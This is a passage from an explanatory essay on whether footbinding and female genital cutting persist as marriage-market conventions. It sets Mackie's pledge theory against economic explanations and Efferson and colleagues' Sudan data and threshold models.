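But 300,000 members were fewer than one in a thousand of China's roughly 400 million people. Mackie would answer that marriage markets were local. An association could include a large share of the families in one town, and once that town had changed, its families could help to tip neighbouring markets where they also looked for spouses. Testing this would require knowing how many families had pledged in each place before the custom collapsed there.

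The anthropologist Hill Gates raised a more serious objection. Almost none of the women Gates surveyed remembered hearing a campaign against footbinding. Binding was more common where girls did seated work, such as making textiles at home, and it declined as factory goods replaced those textiles. Mackie replied that the campaigns could have influenced rural families indirectly, through the example of the elite, and that families had always weighed a daughter's marriage prospects against the need for her labour.

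Later research strengthened the economic explanation. A study led by Melissa Brown, based on interviews with thousands of elderly women, suggests that families used footbinding to keep girls, some as young as five, making handicrafts to sell (described in Harvard University, 2018). If this was the main reason, the payoff from binding fell as handicraft income disappeared, and families could have stopped one by one without any committed group. The two explanations can also combine, because a lower payoff from binding reduces the number of pledges needed to tip a marriage market.

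### Female genital cutting

Mackie proposed the same remedy for female genital cutting, the removal or injury of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons, which can cause lifelong illness and sometimes death. As with footbinding, nearly everyone in some communities practises it, mothers defend it, and families say a daughter needs it to marry. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, about 60% of the women and men thought the practice should end, yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. Mackie took this as a sign that people were trapped in a convention most of them would rather abandon.

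Some villages in Senegal, starting with Malicounda, later invented a similar pledge without knowing of this argument. Mackie reports that the pledge succeeded there and that nearby villages devised their own. Development agencies then organised similar public declarations in many places and spent millions of dollars a year on programmes based on the idea.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested the theory behind these programmes in Sudan. In their basic model, a successful marriage is worth b to a family, and cutting a daughter costs c, which is less than b. Two families can arrange a marriage only if they follow the same practice. If a share m of families cut, cutting pays m·b − c on average and not cutting pays (1 − m)·b. Cutting is therefore better only when

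m > (b + c)/(2b).

In the terms of the earlier sections, giving up cutting is B. Its threshold is q = (b − c)/(2b), where b is the value of a marriage and c is the cost of cutting. This is always below one half, so B is risk-dominant as well as better. If c is half of b, q is 1/4.

The model predicts that in each community either everyone cuts or nobody does. Efferson and colleagues checked this with about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in Gezira. Parents there usually have the cutting done by the summer before school begins, and put henna on the girl's feet when it is done. Photographers therefore took pictures of the girls' toenails, where traces of henna last for weeks, and doctors asked the girls about it during a routine medical examination. Neither method relied on parents, who may not answer truthfully.

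One community had a cutting rate of 100%. The rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap that would separate communities with a cutting norm from those without one. A statistical model that gave each community its own rate fitted the data far better than one with two types of community.

Efferson and colleagues tested in two ways whether a village might contain two groups, each marrying internally and following its own norm. They asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and in every community some said yes and others said no. In an extended model that allowed for such differences, and for families sorting into separate marriage groups, no mixture of cutting and non-cutting families was stable. They also gave 2,260 adults a test of automatic positive or negative associations with cut and uncut girls. Two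 rival norms should produce two peaks in the scores, but there was only one.

The single peak is weaker evidence against two norms than it seems, and weaker than the cutting rates. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, the combined scores show two peaks only when the group averages are more than two standard deviations apart, so a noisy test could hide two norms.

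### If families have different thresholds

A defender of Mackie's account can reply that families differ. Mackie had already suggested that the diagram could represent a mixture of ordinary families and a few who think the custom especially evil. Efferson and colleagues say coordination probably matters to some families, but others may cut for religious reasons or because they believe cutting makes women more feminine.

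Suppose that in a village of 100 families, 30 never cut their daughters and 30 always do. The other 40 cut unless at least 40% of families don't. This village has two stable states, with either 30 or 70 families not cutting. The cutting rate is not close to 0% or 100% in either state, and if the numbers of each kind of family vary from village to village, the cutting rates will too. The Sudanese data rule out a single threshold shared by all families, but not a population like this one.

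In such a village, a campaign's effect depends on whom it recruits. With 30 families already not cutting, it would have to persuade only 10 of the 40 followers to stop. The other 30 followers would then stop too, and all 40 would have reason not to resume after the campaign ended. But if the campaign recruits the 30 families who already don't cut, it adds no new ones. The University of Zurich, where several of the researchers worked, raised this concern about public declarations, which may only gather families who were already inclined to stop. A declaration by those families could still help if others had underestimated how many there were, just as the poll helped in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment.

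Efferson told the journalist Dewedar that the study had not tested any interventions, so it could not show that one works better than another. A single survey of cutting rates also cannot show how many families are followers. Researchers could find out by running a trial in which they randomly choose which families to approach in each village, then track the practices of all the others for some years after the campaign ends.
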